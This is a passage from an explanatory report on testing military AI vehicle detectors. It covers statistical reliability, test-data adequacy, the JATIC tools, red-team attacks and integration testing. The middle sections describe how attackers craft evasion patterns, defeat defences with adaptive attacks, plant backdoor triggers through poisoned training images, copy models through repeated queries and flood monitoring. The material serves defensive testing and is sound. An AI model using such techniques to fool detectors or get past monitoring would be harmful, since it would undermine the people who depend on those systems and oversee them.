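The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but frames from one video are not. Ten seconds of footage of one truck at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, which would be enough for the 99% claim if they were independent. But the truck, background, light and camera barely change between frames. If the detector recognises the truck in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in most of the others, so the clip is closer to one trial than to 300.

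Statisticians estimate the loss using ρ, the correlation between results within a clip. When each clip has m frames, n frames are worth roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With ten clips of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 trials. Even if the detector made no mistakes, 19 trials would support a claim of only about 85% reliability at 95% confidence. Testers would do better to count each encounter with a different vehicle as one trial and spread the encounters over many flights.

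Independent trials must also represent the conditions the reliability claim covers. If the hypothetical detector's 299 encounters all took place over the same desert on different days, they would support a claim about that desert but provide little evidence about the detector's reliability over a forest.

### Covering many conditions

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector finds 873 of 900 vehicles in the desert (97%) and 77 of 100 in snow (77%). Its overall recall is 95%, the same as for a model that finds 95% in both places. Testers therefore need results for each important condition, with enough vehicles in each to make the figures meaningful.

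Testers could change one condition at a time, but they would miss conditions that reduce reliability only in combination. Suppose recall is 96% by day at low altitude, 92% by day at high altitude and 90% at night at low altitude. Adding the two losses gives an estimate of 86% for a high flight at night, but the true figure could be 60%, because vehicles that already look small from high altitude lose their remaining detail in the dark.

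A *designed experiment* varies several conditions together according to a plan, so that testers can estimate their separate and combined effects. Each flight supplies evidence about every condition in the plan. The plan also keeps testers from confusing two causes, such as snow and an old camera if every snow flight used that camera. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends designed experiments and related statistical methods in its autonomous systems guidebook, which calls them "scientific test and analysis techniques".

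Ten conditions with three settings each make 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Combinatorial testing allows testers to cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination. This takes at least nine flights, because any two conditions have nine combinations of settings. Mathematicians have published designs that cover all the pairs for ten such conditions in 15 flights or fewer. Covering every group of three settings would take at least 27 flights, and in practice more.

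Fifteen flights could cover the pairs but could not by themselves establish a reliability of 99%. If each flight passed 20 well-separated vehicles, testers would have 300 encounters, about the number the formula requires. But vehicles on the same flight share the weather and the camera, so they would provide somewhat weaker evidence than 300 independent trials. Each setting would appear in about five flights, with roughly 100 vehicles, and each pair of settings might appear in only one or two flights. That is enough to detect a large drop in recall in snow but not to measure a small one precisely. A sensible plan would be to use the 15 flights to look for conditions where recall falls, then add flights in those conditions.

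Differential testing helps when testers have plenty of footage but few labels. Besides comparing two versions of a detector, they can compare its answers on an image and on a slightly altered copy. If the detector finds a truck in the original but not in a slightly brighter copy, at least one answer is wrong, and testers can tell this without a label. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* covers DeepTest, which searches for failures by changing brightness, contrast, scale, position and rotation, and DeepXplore, which compares models while trying to activate as many of their internal units, called neurons, as possible. Activating more neurons can uncover unusual behaviour, but activating all of them does not cover every condition of the mission, so high neuron coverage is weak evidence of reliability.

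Fuzz testing is useful mainly for finding individual faults in the software around the model, which engineers can then fix. Testers could feed the invented system half-empty frames, corrupted video or a negative altitude and check whether it stops, freezes or reports a vehicle in pure noise. The share of random inputs that cause a failure can't be used to estimate how often the system will fail in use, because those inputs don't resemble the mission.

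### Judging whether the test data are adequate

The 2024 manual requires operational testers to define what makes their testing adequate, and it suggests two measures. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. The other is how well the combinations of features in the test data match those in the operational environment. The manual gives no formula or minimum value for either, so test teams have to develop their own.

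To measure diversity, testers could use a second model to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. They could then calculate the distance from each test image to the closest training image. If most distances were close to zero, the test would mainly show that the detector remembers what it has seen. Larger distances are not always better, since irrelevant images such as holiday photographs would also be far from the training data. The distances also depend on the second model, which may ignore the sensor noise that confuses the detector.

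Comparing the test set with expected operations is a more direct way to check its relevance. In the example with ten conditions, there are 405 possible pairs of settings. If the hypothetical test set contained 324 of them, its coverage would be 80%, and testers could list the 81 missing pairs. They should then ask users which of those pairs will occur on the mission. A missing combination of snow and low sun may matter a great deal, but a missing combination of snow and a tropical port does not.

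Even if the model doesn't change, its average recall depends on the proportion of vehicles in each condition. The invented detector found 97% of vehicles in the desert and 77% in snow. If 60% of the vehicles on its next mission will be in snow and the rest in the desert, its expected recall is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 77%, or 85%. Testers can recalculate the average for each new mission if they recorded results for each condition and the new vehicles in each condition are similar to those tested.

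It makes sense to report results separately for the familiar images in the independent test dataset and for images from outside the training distribution, which are of a kind the model did not learn from. A commander learns more from a recall of 95% on familiar terrain and 82% on new terrain than from a combined figure, which would depend on how many images of each kind the testers included.

For some unfamiliar images, the best outcome is low confidence. If the invented detector has never seen a harvester, a low-confidence answer is safer than a confident report of a tank. Testers can also move away from the training data in steps, for example from light snow to heavy snow, to find where performance starts to fall. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends checking whether performance declines gradually or suddenly at these boundaries. A gradual decline gives operators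 some warning and makes estimates of performance between tested conditions more trustworthy.

Public datasets are useful for comparing models but make poor independent tests, because developers may already have trained on them. For example, VEDAI, a dataset of small vehicles in aerial images, would suit an early comparison of detectors.

The guidebook suggests comparing artificial images with real ones using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which images in a set vary. Testers can run it separately on the real and artificial images and compare the results. Similar results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may rely on a detail that contributes little to the overall variation. Testers should also compare the detector's scores on the two kinds of image.

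Developers who add many examples of a rare object to the training data can create the opposite problem, which the guidebook calls "giraffing". A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may find giraffes where there are none. If the developer of the invented detector added thousands of images of missile launchers, testers would need to check whether it reports launchers in ordinary footage that has none, as well as whether it misses real ones.

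### CDAO's tools for testing models

In November 2022, CDAO began looking for companies to build common testing software called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), as Bennet (2022) reported in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. Kitware, a contractor on the project, says in *CDAO JATIC* that programmes had been building their own tools, which often did not work together.

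JATIC covers only the testing of models because the same model-testing tools can serve many missions, while later stages of testing require knowledge of a particular field, according to CDAO's briefing *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). CDAO started with image classification and object detection, so the tools fit the invented detector well.

OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists the main components. DataEval examines datasets, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) degrades images realistically, and the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) shows which parts of an image influence an answer. Testers could apply them to the invented detector as follows:

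| Tool | What it measures or does | Possible use on the invented detector | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataEval: bias | Finds correlations that a model could use as shortcuts | Discover that most tanks appear on sand | A correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it |
| DataEval: feasibility | Estimates the error that no model could avoid on the dataset | Check whether trucks and buses look different enough at the planned altitude | The result applies only to that dataset and its labels |
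| DataEval: cleaning | Finds duplicates, outliers and poor-quality images | Remove copies that appear in both training and test data | An outlier may be a rare launcher that testers need |
| DataEval: shift | Compares operational data with training data | Detect that a new region looks different | A difference may not affect performance |
| NRTK | Applies realistic changes to images | Measure recall as haze or blur increases | The simulated effect may not match the real camera |
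| XAITK | Maps the image areas that influence an answer | See whether the model responds to the tank or the sand | The map shows where the model responds but not why |

The feasibility tool could help a programme avoid setting an impossible accuracy requirement. If it estimated that 8% of vehicles in the invented dataset were impossible to classify correctly, no amount of training would produce 95% accuracy on that dataset. The programme would need a better camera, images taken from a lower altitude or a lower accuracy requirement.

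With NRTK, testers could measure recall on clear images and then on copies with increasing haze. If recall fell from 95% to 93% in light haze and 71% in heavy haze, they could plan a real flight in conditions near the haze level where recall dropped sharply. The flight would also show whether the artificial haze was realistic. Altered copies of the same image are not independent trials, so testers with images of 30 vehicles cannot use the toolkit to reach the 299 that a reliability claim might need.

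A common software interface called MAITE connects the tools. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how testers can use MAITE to run the same evaluation on original and degraded images. Another component stores the results so that testers can compare models and datasets. When a developer releases a new version every few weeks, testers can repeat all the measurements and look only at what changed.

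In late July 2026, CDAO still listed JATIC among its resources for programmes. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and said its existing programmes would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The article does not mention JATIC, and the project's current funding is unclear. NRTK and XAITK are open source, so testers could keep using them if central support ended, but someone would have to maintain them as cameras and models changed.

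It is also unclear how much military programmes use the tools or what they have found. It is hard to find published tests of a named military model that give the number of independent trials, the conditions and the error rates. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of conditions in which a detector fails. But without these details, outsiders can judge only the methods. They cannot tell, for example, whether a programme that reports 95% recall counted vehicles or video frames.

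## Testing resistance to deliberate manipulation

Tests on ordinary images measure how reliable a model is when nobody is trying to make it fail. To test it against deliberate attacks, a *red team* of testers plays the adversary. They alter images to fool the model, tamper with copies of its training data and query it to try to uncover confidential information. Their results depend heavily on how much they know and what they are allowed to access, so they start by describing the attacker they will imitate.

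### Describing the attacker

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, what they know about the system, which parts of it they can access and how much they can spend. An infantry unit that wants to hide its trucks from the hypothetical drone detector can paint them but may know almost nothing about the model. An intelligence service with the same goal may have recovered a crashed drone with the model still on board. It could test thousands of paint patterns on that copy before painting any trucks.

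Under DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), planners have to collect much of this information for every system. Their risk assessment draws on current intelligence about the adversary's means, opportunity and motive, and their test plans must account for both the most likely and the most dangerous course of action. For the invented detector, a team might describe four attackers:

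| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and access | What the red team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground unit | Hide its trucks | Knows that the drones use AI, and controls only its own vehicles | Paint, nets and publicly available detectors |
| Intelligence service with a captured drone | Hide trucks across a whole region | Has the complete model and can query it without limit | The model's structure and parameters |
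| Intruder at the labelling contractor | Make the detector ignore one type of launcher | Can alter some training images and labels | A copy of the training data and permission to change 0.1% of it |
| Insider with a user account | Learn what the detector can find | Can submit images and see the answers | An ordinary account with its normal query limit |

In a *white-box* test, testers have full knowledge of the model, while in a *black-box* test they have access only to its inputs and outputs. White-box testing finds weaknesses faster and gives a more cautious estimate of resistance. Black-box testing is closer to what a poorly informed enemy could do, but a red team's failure to manipulate the model in two weeks is little evidence that an enemy would fail given two years. A programme that has the resources for both should run both, and record the working days, queries and equipment used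 in each successful attack.

The attacker may also ignore the model's weaknesses. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Air Force. Their study committee judged in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that attackers would most likely reach an AI component through ordinary cyber access to its data, model, software or output. Someone who can change the detector's output to "no vehicles" does not need to paint the vehicles to fool it. The committee added that traditional threats, such as software flaws and insiders, frequently outweigh the new ones.

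### Four kinds of attack

The 2024 manual defines evasion, data poisoning, extraction and interrogation differently from the 2025 taxonomy of machine learning attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These differences affect what a test team can claim to have tested.

*Evasion* can hide real targets or create false ones, such as a decoy that a detector reports as a missile launcher. NIST uses the word only for attacks on deployed models, but the Department of Defense defines it as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system into avoiding its intended function or giving inaccurate results. Read literally, the department's definition includes poisoning, so a test plan should specify which meaning applies.

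*Data poisoning* can happen without a break-in. If a developer collects images from public websites, an enemy could post altered pictures of its own vehicles there. Some poisoning lowers performance generally, while some plants a *backdoor*, a weakness that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The National Academies describe backdoor attacks that alter training images but leave the labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Poisoning can also happen after fielding. If a unit retrains the invented detector on its own footage, an enemy can influence the next version by choosing which vehicles the drone sees.

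NIST concentrates on poisoning during training, while the Department of Defense also counts tampering with validation and test data as poisoning. The wider definition is useful because an attacker who removed the hardest images from a test set would help a weak model get approved without changing the model.

*Extraction* usually means copying a model by sending it many inputs and training a second model on the answers. NIST groups this with attacks that reveal training data. An enemy could learn from a military model's training images which sites a country photographs and in how much detail. The manual defines extraction only as retrieving information from data, so a team could claim to have tested it without trying to copy the model.

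*Interrogation* means querying a system for information, which legitimate users also do. NIST has no attack by that name and treats the ability to send queries as one of an attacker's capabilities. An enemy can sometimes interrogate a system without a computer, for example by setting out decoys of different sizes and watching which ones bring the drone back for a second pass. Each decoy serves as a query, although a slow one with an ambiguous answer. The manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover prompt injection, an attack on language models.

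Attackers can combine these methods. They might query the invented detector until they have a good copy, search for a paint pattern that defeats the copy, and then use that pattern against the original. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Query limits can slow the copying. If a good copy takes 50,000 answers and each account gets 100 a day, one account needs 500 days, but an attacker who captures a drone running the detector can query it without a daily limit.

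### What the manuals require

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires live fire testing to address the four attacks. It also lists "counter-AI techniques", a term the glossary does not define. The term could be a general name for the four attacks or a fifth item that covers everything else. Testers must also consider the larger *attack surface* of an AI system, meaning all the points where an attacker could get in, cause an effect or take data out. These include the data, the model and the sensors.

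The wording is weaker for tests of the model itself, which "may include" tracking its performance under adversarial attack. In operational testing, test plans must account for malicious data poisoning, and evaluators must consider the system's security. Neither rule clearly requires anyone to attempt an evasion attack.

This matters most for systems that have no live fire programme. In principle there should be few of these, because DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) applies to systems bought through any acquisition pathway and covers cyber and other non-physical threats. Testers repeat cooperative tests, in which they work openly with the system's owners, for each acquisition decision. Whether they also repeat adversarial tests depends on the pathway. An image-sorting tool on a headquarters server, with no crew to protect and no warhead, could plausibly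 go without any of these tests. Its programme could explain how it guards against poisoned data, pass its operational test and field the tool before anyone had tried to fool it. A careful programme manager would include attacks in the test strategy anyway, so that the people and money for them are available.

None of these manuals appears to set a pass mark for resistance to attack. In its guide to cybersecurity risk in AI systems, DoD (2025) also concedes that no single set of cybersecurity criteria is sufficient for every model. Each programme therefore has to write its own requirement, and "robust against adversarial attack" is too vague to test. A testable version for the invented detector might be:

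- The detector finds at least 80% of trucks in daylight from 3,000 metres.
- The red team may cover up to a tenth of each truck's visible surface.
- The red team has full access to the model and 20 working days to prepare.

### How testers search for an evasion attack

Finding an input that fools a model is an optimisation problem. Suppose the invented detector gives an image x of a truck the score s(x), and reports a truck when the score is above a threshold. The red team looks for a change, δ, that lowers the score as far as possible:

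minimise s(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image looking normal to a person. With full access to the model, testers can calculate how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They move every pixel a little in the harmful direction, recalculate and repeat, often for dozens of steps. Without that access, they estimate those responses by submitting altered images and comparing the model's outputs, which takes far more queries.

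Tiny changes to an image can do great damage because their effects add up. In a simplified model that scores images of 10,000 pixels, suppose that changing any one pixel from black to white raises or lowers the score by 0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 2% of that range, always in the harmful direction, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02, a hundredth as much. Real detectors are more complicated, but the example helps explain why a model can do well on naturally degraded images and still fail against an attacker.

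An attack of this kind is called *digital* because the attacker has to change the pixels after the camera has recorded them, for instance by breaking into the video link. A *physical* attack changes the truck, and one painted pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The red team therefore simulates many views and looks for the pattern with the lowest average score across them, using only colours that paint or a printer can reproduce.

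Much of a pattern's detail can be lost before the image reaches the model. If each pixel of the hypothetical camera covers 10 centimetres of ground, a panel one metre square fills only 10 by 10 pixels, and the camera blurs any finer detail. Dust, shadows and video compression remove more. It makes sense to test in stages, starting with thousands of cheap digital trials, then simulated views, then a printed panel on a parked truck, and finally a flight. Each stage should include a plain panel of the same size, because covering part of a truck may make it harder to detect, whatever the panel's pattern.

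Defences need to be tested with attacks designed to defeat them. Suppose the developer adds a filter that smooths each image before the detector processes it, and the success rate of the red team's old pattern falls from 60% to 8%. That result applies only to an attacker who does not know about the filter. In an *adaptive attack*, the red team includes the filter in its search for a new pattern that will still work after smoothing. If the new pattern succeeds 50% of the time, the filter offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

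Developers have often overlooked attacks tailored to their defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculations harder. They designed attacks for each of the seven and defeated six completely and the seventh partly. A programme should treat a defence as unproven until people who know exactly how it works have tried to break it.

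Testers can also check whether their attack works properly. Allowing bigger changes to the input should never make the best attack less successful, and with no limit on the change it should succeed almost every time. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. If the results break these rules, the attack software probably has a fault, and a low success rate is weak evidence that the model resists manipulation.

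### Measuring resistance

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test cases that the model still gets right when the red team attacks them. *Attack success rate* is usually the share of cases the model got right before the attack and gets wrong after it. Suppose testers photograph 200 trucks with different panels fitted, and that the invented detector finds no truck with a panel that it missed without one:

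| Panel on the truck | Trucks found | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 95% | – |
| Plain | 180 | 90% | 5% |
| Pattern designed on a public detector | 162 | 81% | 15% |
| Pattern designed with full access to the model | 114 | 57% | 40% |

The 40% is the 76 newly missed trucks divided by the 190 that the detector found before the attack. A team that divided all 86 misses by all 200 trucks would report 43%, because it would include ten trucks that the detector missed even without the attack. The plain panel accounts for ten of the 76 new misses, and the pattern accounts for the other 66. For attacks with decoys, testers would measure how often the pattern causes a false report.

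The success rate of a single attempt understates the danger from an enemy who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. This calculation would not apply to five trucks with the same pattern in the same light, because the pattern would probably work on most of them or on none.

A system may also be vulnerable even if a red team never succeeds against it. After 20 independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. At that rate, an enemy who made five attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The 14% limit applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried, so 20 failed attacks with paint provide no evidence about decoys, poisoned data or patterns invented later.

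Testers cannot sample an enemy's future attacks the way they sample weather and terrain. The National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve as fast as network attacks did in the early 2000s. Test results should therefore list the date and the attack methods used, and testers should repeat the tests when new methods appear.

### Looking for poisoned data and backdoors

An ordinary test on withheld data should reveal poisoning that damages a model's general performance, but a backdoor is much harder to find. Suppose the invented detector has 200,000 training images, and an intruder adds 200 pictures of trucks with an orange square on the roof, all labelled "no vehicle". The trained detector might find 95% of ordinary trucks but only 5% of trucks with the square. It would still pass the independent test, because no truck in the test data has an orange square.

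The National Academies call testing for every possible trigger intractable. A crude list combining 20 shapes, 20 colours, 10 sizes and 100 positions has 400,000 entries, and a computer that checked 100 images a second could try each one on pictures of 100 trucks in just under five days. But the trigger might also be a faint texture or a particular arrangement of ordinary objects, and no list can cover all of those.

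Testers can still reduce the risk by tracing where the images came from, comparing the training set with earlier copies and looking for groups of images whose labels seem odd. They can also test the defences that would operate after fielding. The National Academies suggest causing a model to fail through a simulated backdoor attack, then checking whether the monitoring software detects the failure. For the hypothetical detector, testers could plant the orange-square backdoor in a copy of the model and fly it over marked trucks. If the monitor tracks only the total number of reports per day, it may well miss a few hidden trucks. A successful trial would show that the monitor catches this backdoor, but would not prove that it would catch a subtler one.

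Because testing cannot establish conclusively whether an AI system will resist manipulation, much of the protection has to come from controlling who can change the data. The committee called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

### Combining AI attacks with cyber testing

The February 2026 cyber manual reaches systems that live fire testing may miss. DoW applies it to every system, from early prototypes to equipment already in service that undergoes changes, and requires cyber developmental testing before every decision to authorise a system for use on its networks. The work proceeds roughly as follows:

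1. A cyber working group, with AI experts where appropriate, maps the attack surface.
2. Operators, engineers, defenders and people playing the attacker work through possible attacks in a war game, and rank them by their effect on the mission.
3. Testers measure the system's normal performance and may search it for existing intrusions or backdoors.
4. They attack the system, the developer fixes the faults, and they test again.
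5. The results go to the official who authorises the system and help the operational and live fire testers plan their own work.

The manual gives AI only a short entry in its examples of attack surfaces. Planners should "consider" poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction. The entry does not name evasion, and none of the test types in the manual is specific to AI. Several of them are easy to adapt, though:

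| Test type in the manual | Possible use on the invented detector |
|---|---|
| Supply chain testing | Try to slip altered images past the labelling contractor's checks |
| Penetration testing | Break in and replace the model file with a poisoned version |
| Interface testing | Insert false frames between the camera and the model |
| Threat hunting | Feed in large numbers of automatically generated inputs to set off hidden triggers |
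| Recoverability testing | Time how long a unit takes to restore an earlier, trusted model |
| Purple team testing | Let attackers and defenders share information, so that the attack adapts to the defence |

Two of the manual's rules should make the results more trustworthy. Testers must not leave out a component or change the plan because they know the component will fail. They must also report the techniques or tools each successful attack required, which helps readers judge whether a real enemy could repeat it.

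A model that is easy to fool can nevertheless get through the authorisation process. In its 2025 guide, which is mostly advice, DoD explains that the computers and software hosting a model need an authority to operate, but the model does not need its own. The model goes through a lighter assessment, and the team adds the evidence to the host system's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one. That official is not responsible for the model's performance, but should take it into account.

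Much of the evidence in that file comes from scans for known software flaws. A standard scan would not find a weakness to a certain paint pattern, because that is not the kind of flaw it looks for. The invented detector could therefore have a clean scan and still miss 40% of the painted trucks it would have found without the pattern. The guide does recommend testing AI in a realistic contested environment, and it lists manipulated inputs, poisoning, inference attacks and reverse engineering among the threats to deployed systems. It also advises teams to retest a model after applying security fixes to its host system, since these can change how the model behaves.

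The guide also warns of attacks on monitoring. An enemy could flood a system with useless data to influence its outputs, or send so many suspicious queries that watching for them becomes expensive. A red team could try both against the invented detector and count how many real attacks the defenders then miss.

In September 2025, after the guide came out, DoW announced a new approach to managing cyber risk that includes continuous monitoring and "threat-informed testing". Such testing could help if the threats include attacks on models. Otherwise, programmes could meet the new standard with the same network tests as before.

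### Research programmes, tools and published results

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Researchers had been patching models against one attack at a time, and the programme's aim was to find defences that would work against whole classes of attack. GARD has since ended. Its most useful products for testers are probably its tools, which include Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in public places. The photographs show everyday scenes, mostly from the ground, so a team could use them to check its methods but not to measure how well an aerial detector resists attack.

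GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences that IBM started. CDAO's suite of model-testing tools, JATIC, includes HEART, a version of this library adapted for military testers. Testers can use it to run a standard set of digital attacks each time the developer delivers a new model, which is a good way to notice when an update makes a model more vulnerable. They still need a red team, because a developer can prepare a model for the attacks in a public library, and an enemy will also use others.

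DARPA's current programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), opened to bidders in 2025. While GARD mostly studied models in laboratories, SABER aims to build a red team that can attack complete AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic conditions. The team is meant to combine attacks on AI with cyber attacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming. If SABER succeeds, the department will have people and methods for the tests that the 2024 manual already requires.

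Detailed public results of manipulation tests on named military systems are as hard to find as those of reliability tests. The department could, without revealing a working attack, publish how many systems red teams have attacked and how many needed changes. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how often the required testing takes place.

### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

Some researchers doubt that these attacks deserve so much attention. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that hide objects from military AI. They found many of them infeasible in operations because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed out that well-tried methods that do not target AI, such as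 hiding a truck under trees, can be cheaper.

Drones record many frames of the same target, which gives some support to this view. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90% of frames, and the drone records ten frames different enough to count as independent. The truck stays hidden in all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). If one detection is enough to alert an analyst, the attack fails about two times in three. It would succeed more often if the frames closely resembled each other.

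Physical experiments show that some attacks work outside the laboratory. The National Academies cite work by Eykholt and colleagues, who altered a stop sign so that a classifier took it for a speed limit sign. Their black and white stickers worked in every laboratory image and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. Some of the same researchers later attacked a detector, which has to locate the sign as well as name it. The detector missed the sign in more than 85% of frames indoors, and stickers still hid it in about 64% outdoors. However, these experiments used flat signs at short range, and the researchers knew the models well. It is much harder to fool a model that is viewing a dusty truck from 3,000 metres.

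The argument depends largely on how hard it is for an enemy to get that knowledge. If the developer built the detector on a public model, an enemy can start from the same one. If every drone carries the same detector, an enemy can get a copy of it by capturing one drone. If developing a pattern costs $500,000 and the enemy paints it on 1,000 trucks, the development cost is $500 a truck, which could be less than the price of a good camouflage net. An enemy might still prefer the net because it would also hide the truck from human eyes.

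The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* argues that cyber attacks on AI often take less expertise and money than designing and training the system did. Making a model more resistant often reduces its performance, and fixing one weakness can worsen another. This general argument does not show that any particular paint pattern works in the field, but it suggests that a programme should measure ordinary recall again after adding a defence. If the invented detector gained resistance to patterns that no enemy used but missed 5% more unpainted trucks, the unit would be worse off.

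Zhang and colleagues give good reasons to test nets, decoys and simple paint first, since any enemy can use them, and to spend less on testing attacks that require perfect knowledge. Their findings are a weaker reason to skip the other tests. They studied attacks that hide objects, so their results do not settle how practical it is to poison training data or create false targets. The cost of designing an attack may also have fallen since they wrote in 2022.

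A rare successful attack could also do damage far beyond one missed truck. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry published in September, examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution between states. A commander whose detector fails in a crisis may not know whether the cause is fog, a bad update or an enemy, and could respond to an attack that never happened. Testers can prepare for this by giving investigators logs and images from both accidental and deliberate failures and measuring how often they identify the cause correctly.

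## Testing the whole system with its operators in the field

A model can find vehicles reliably and withstand a red team's attacks, yet fail once engineers install it in a drone. The drone's processor may be too small to run the model in its original form, the camera may send bad data, and the analysts may believe false reports or ignore correct ones. Testers therefore evaluate the model again as part of the complete system, first on a workbench and in simulators, then in the field with the people who will use it.

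### Why a good model can fail once installed

Developers often compress a model to fit a vehicle's small processor. One common method stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but rounds the values. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly and can push a correct detection below the reporting threshold. Accuracy may fall most on difficult images. Suppose compression leaves the invented detector's recall at 96% on 900 large vehicles but cuts it from 86% to 66% on 100 small ones. Overall recall falls only from 95% to 93%, so testers who compare only the averages could miss the drop on small vehicles.

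Some faults make the system wrong even when the model's output is correct. If a mechanic mounts the invented drone's camera one degree off, the system will place a vehicle 3,000 metres below about 52 metres from its true position. If the drone is flying at 30 metres per second and its position reading is half a second old, the error can grow by up to another 15 metres. Tests on stored images cannot reveal either error, because the detector still draws its box in the right place in the image. A frozen video feed can be harder to notice, because the detector will keep reporting the same empty road.

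Delay can build up in the human part of the system too. The invented detector made 1,094 reports on 100,000 image tiles. If those tiles arrive evenly over an hour and an analyst needs five seconds per report, one analyst can check only 720 reports in the hour. That leaves 374, the last of which will wait about 31 minutes. A truck moving at 54 kilometres an hour could travel 28 kilometres in that time. Two analysts could keep up, so the number of analysts is part of the system under test, just as the processor is.

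When a radio link fails, some systems store their reports and send them later. If the hypothetical drone sends old reports without their original times, an analyst will mistake them for new ones. Testers should cut the link at several points in the mission, including halfway through a message, and check what appears on the analyst's screen when the link is restored.

A system that combines several models can also fail in ways that none of them would alone. Suppose one model finds vehicles, another tracks them, and each handles 95% of vehicles correctly. Together they succeed on 95% if they fail on the same vehicles, but on 90% if they fail on different ones. One model's output can change what another model receives. If a third model points the camera at whatever the detector reports, a false alarm on a shed may keep the camera on the shed while a convoy passes behind the drone.

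### Integration tests

In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense lists what integration tests "must include", which is firmer than its wording for tests of the model alone. For the invented detector, testers could meet the main requirements like this:

| What the tests must cover | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The model's interaction with other components and with people | Follow 200 detections from the camera to the analyst's screen and check the picture, position and time of each |
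| The model on its planned hardware and software, including any effects of compression | Run the same images on the drone's processor and on the developer's computer |
| The model's behaviour in operational test cases | Search for a convoy over farmland, forest and a town |
| The consequences of errors and weaknesses | Feed in a wrong altitude and see whether anyone notices |
| Unexpected behaviour, and responses to invalid inputs | Run the detector and the camera-pointing model together for hours, then send blank frames |

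When the drone misses a truck, testers can narrow down which part failed by replaying the raw video from the flight to the original model in a laboratory. If the original model finds the truck, the fault is probably in the installation, for example in the compression or the link between camera and processor. If it also misses the truck, the fault is more likely in the model or the camera. The drone has to be set up before the flight to store raw video, which takes far more memory than storing its reports.

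The frameworks in CDAO (2024) sensibly treat integration, human use and operational performance separately, since testing them takes different people and equipment. Engineers can check at a workbench whether reports reach the screen intact. To learn whether a unit finds convoys sooner with the detector, testers need trained analysts, a realistic mission and a comparison with the unit's current methods. If the unit does no better, the earlier integration results help testers judge whether the cause is the equipment or the way people use it.

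Test organisations also hold readiness reviews before testing begins. Under the manual, they use the mission-based risk assessment and any major disruption to the programme to decide when to repeat a review. A late change of processor would be a good reason to repeat one for the hypothetical detector, even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

### Combining real tests with simulation

Testers can combine live, virtual and constructive testing, which differ in how much of the test is real:

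| Kind of test | Example with the invented detector | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: real people and equipment | Analysts search for real trucks with a flying drone | Faults that nobody thought to simulate | Few runs, and some conditions are too dangerous |
| Virtual: real people, simulated equipment | Analysts at real desks watch computer-generated video | How people react to the same rare failure | People may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake |
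| Constructive: simulated people and equipment | A computer runs 10,000 missions overnight | Which combinations of conditions deserve a live test | The results depend on assumptions about how people behave |

A single trial can include all three. The hypothetical drone could fly over ten real trucks while software adds 50 simulated ones to its video and a computer controls an enemy force. Analysts would face a realistic amount of work without the cost of 60 real trucks. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to combine live systems with simulation so that they can safely study how systems behave when they fail or are damaged. The law still requires live operational tests for major weapon programmes.

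Before they rely on simulated results, testers could validate a simulation for the invented detector as follows:

1. Decide how it will be used and how large an error is acceptable, such as ten percentage points of recall.
2. Fly live missions in a range of conditions and withhold some of the results from the people who build the simulation.
3. Recreate the withheld missions in the simulation, with the same routes, vehicles, light and weather.
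4. Compare both the overall recall and the particular vehicles that the detector missed.
5. Ask the responsible organisation to accredit the simulation only for conditions that the comparison supports.

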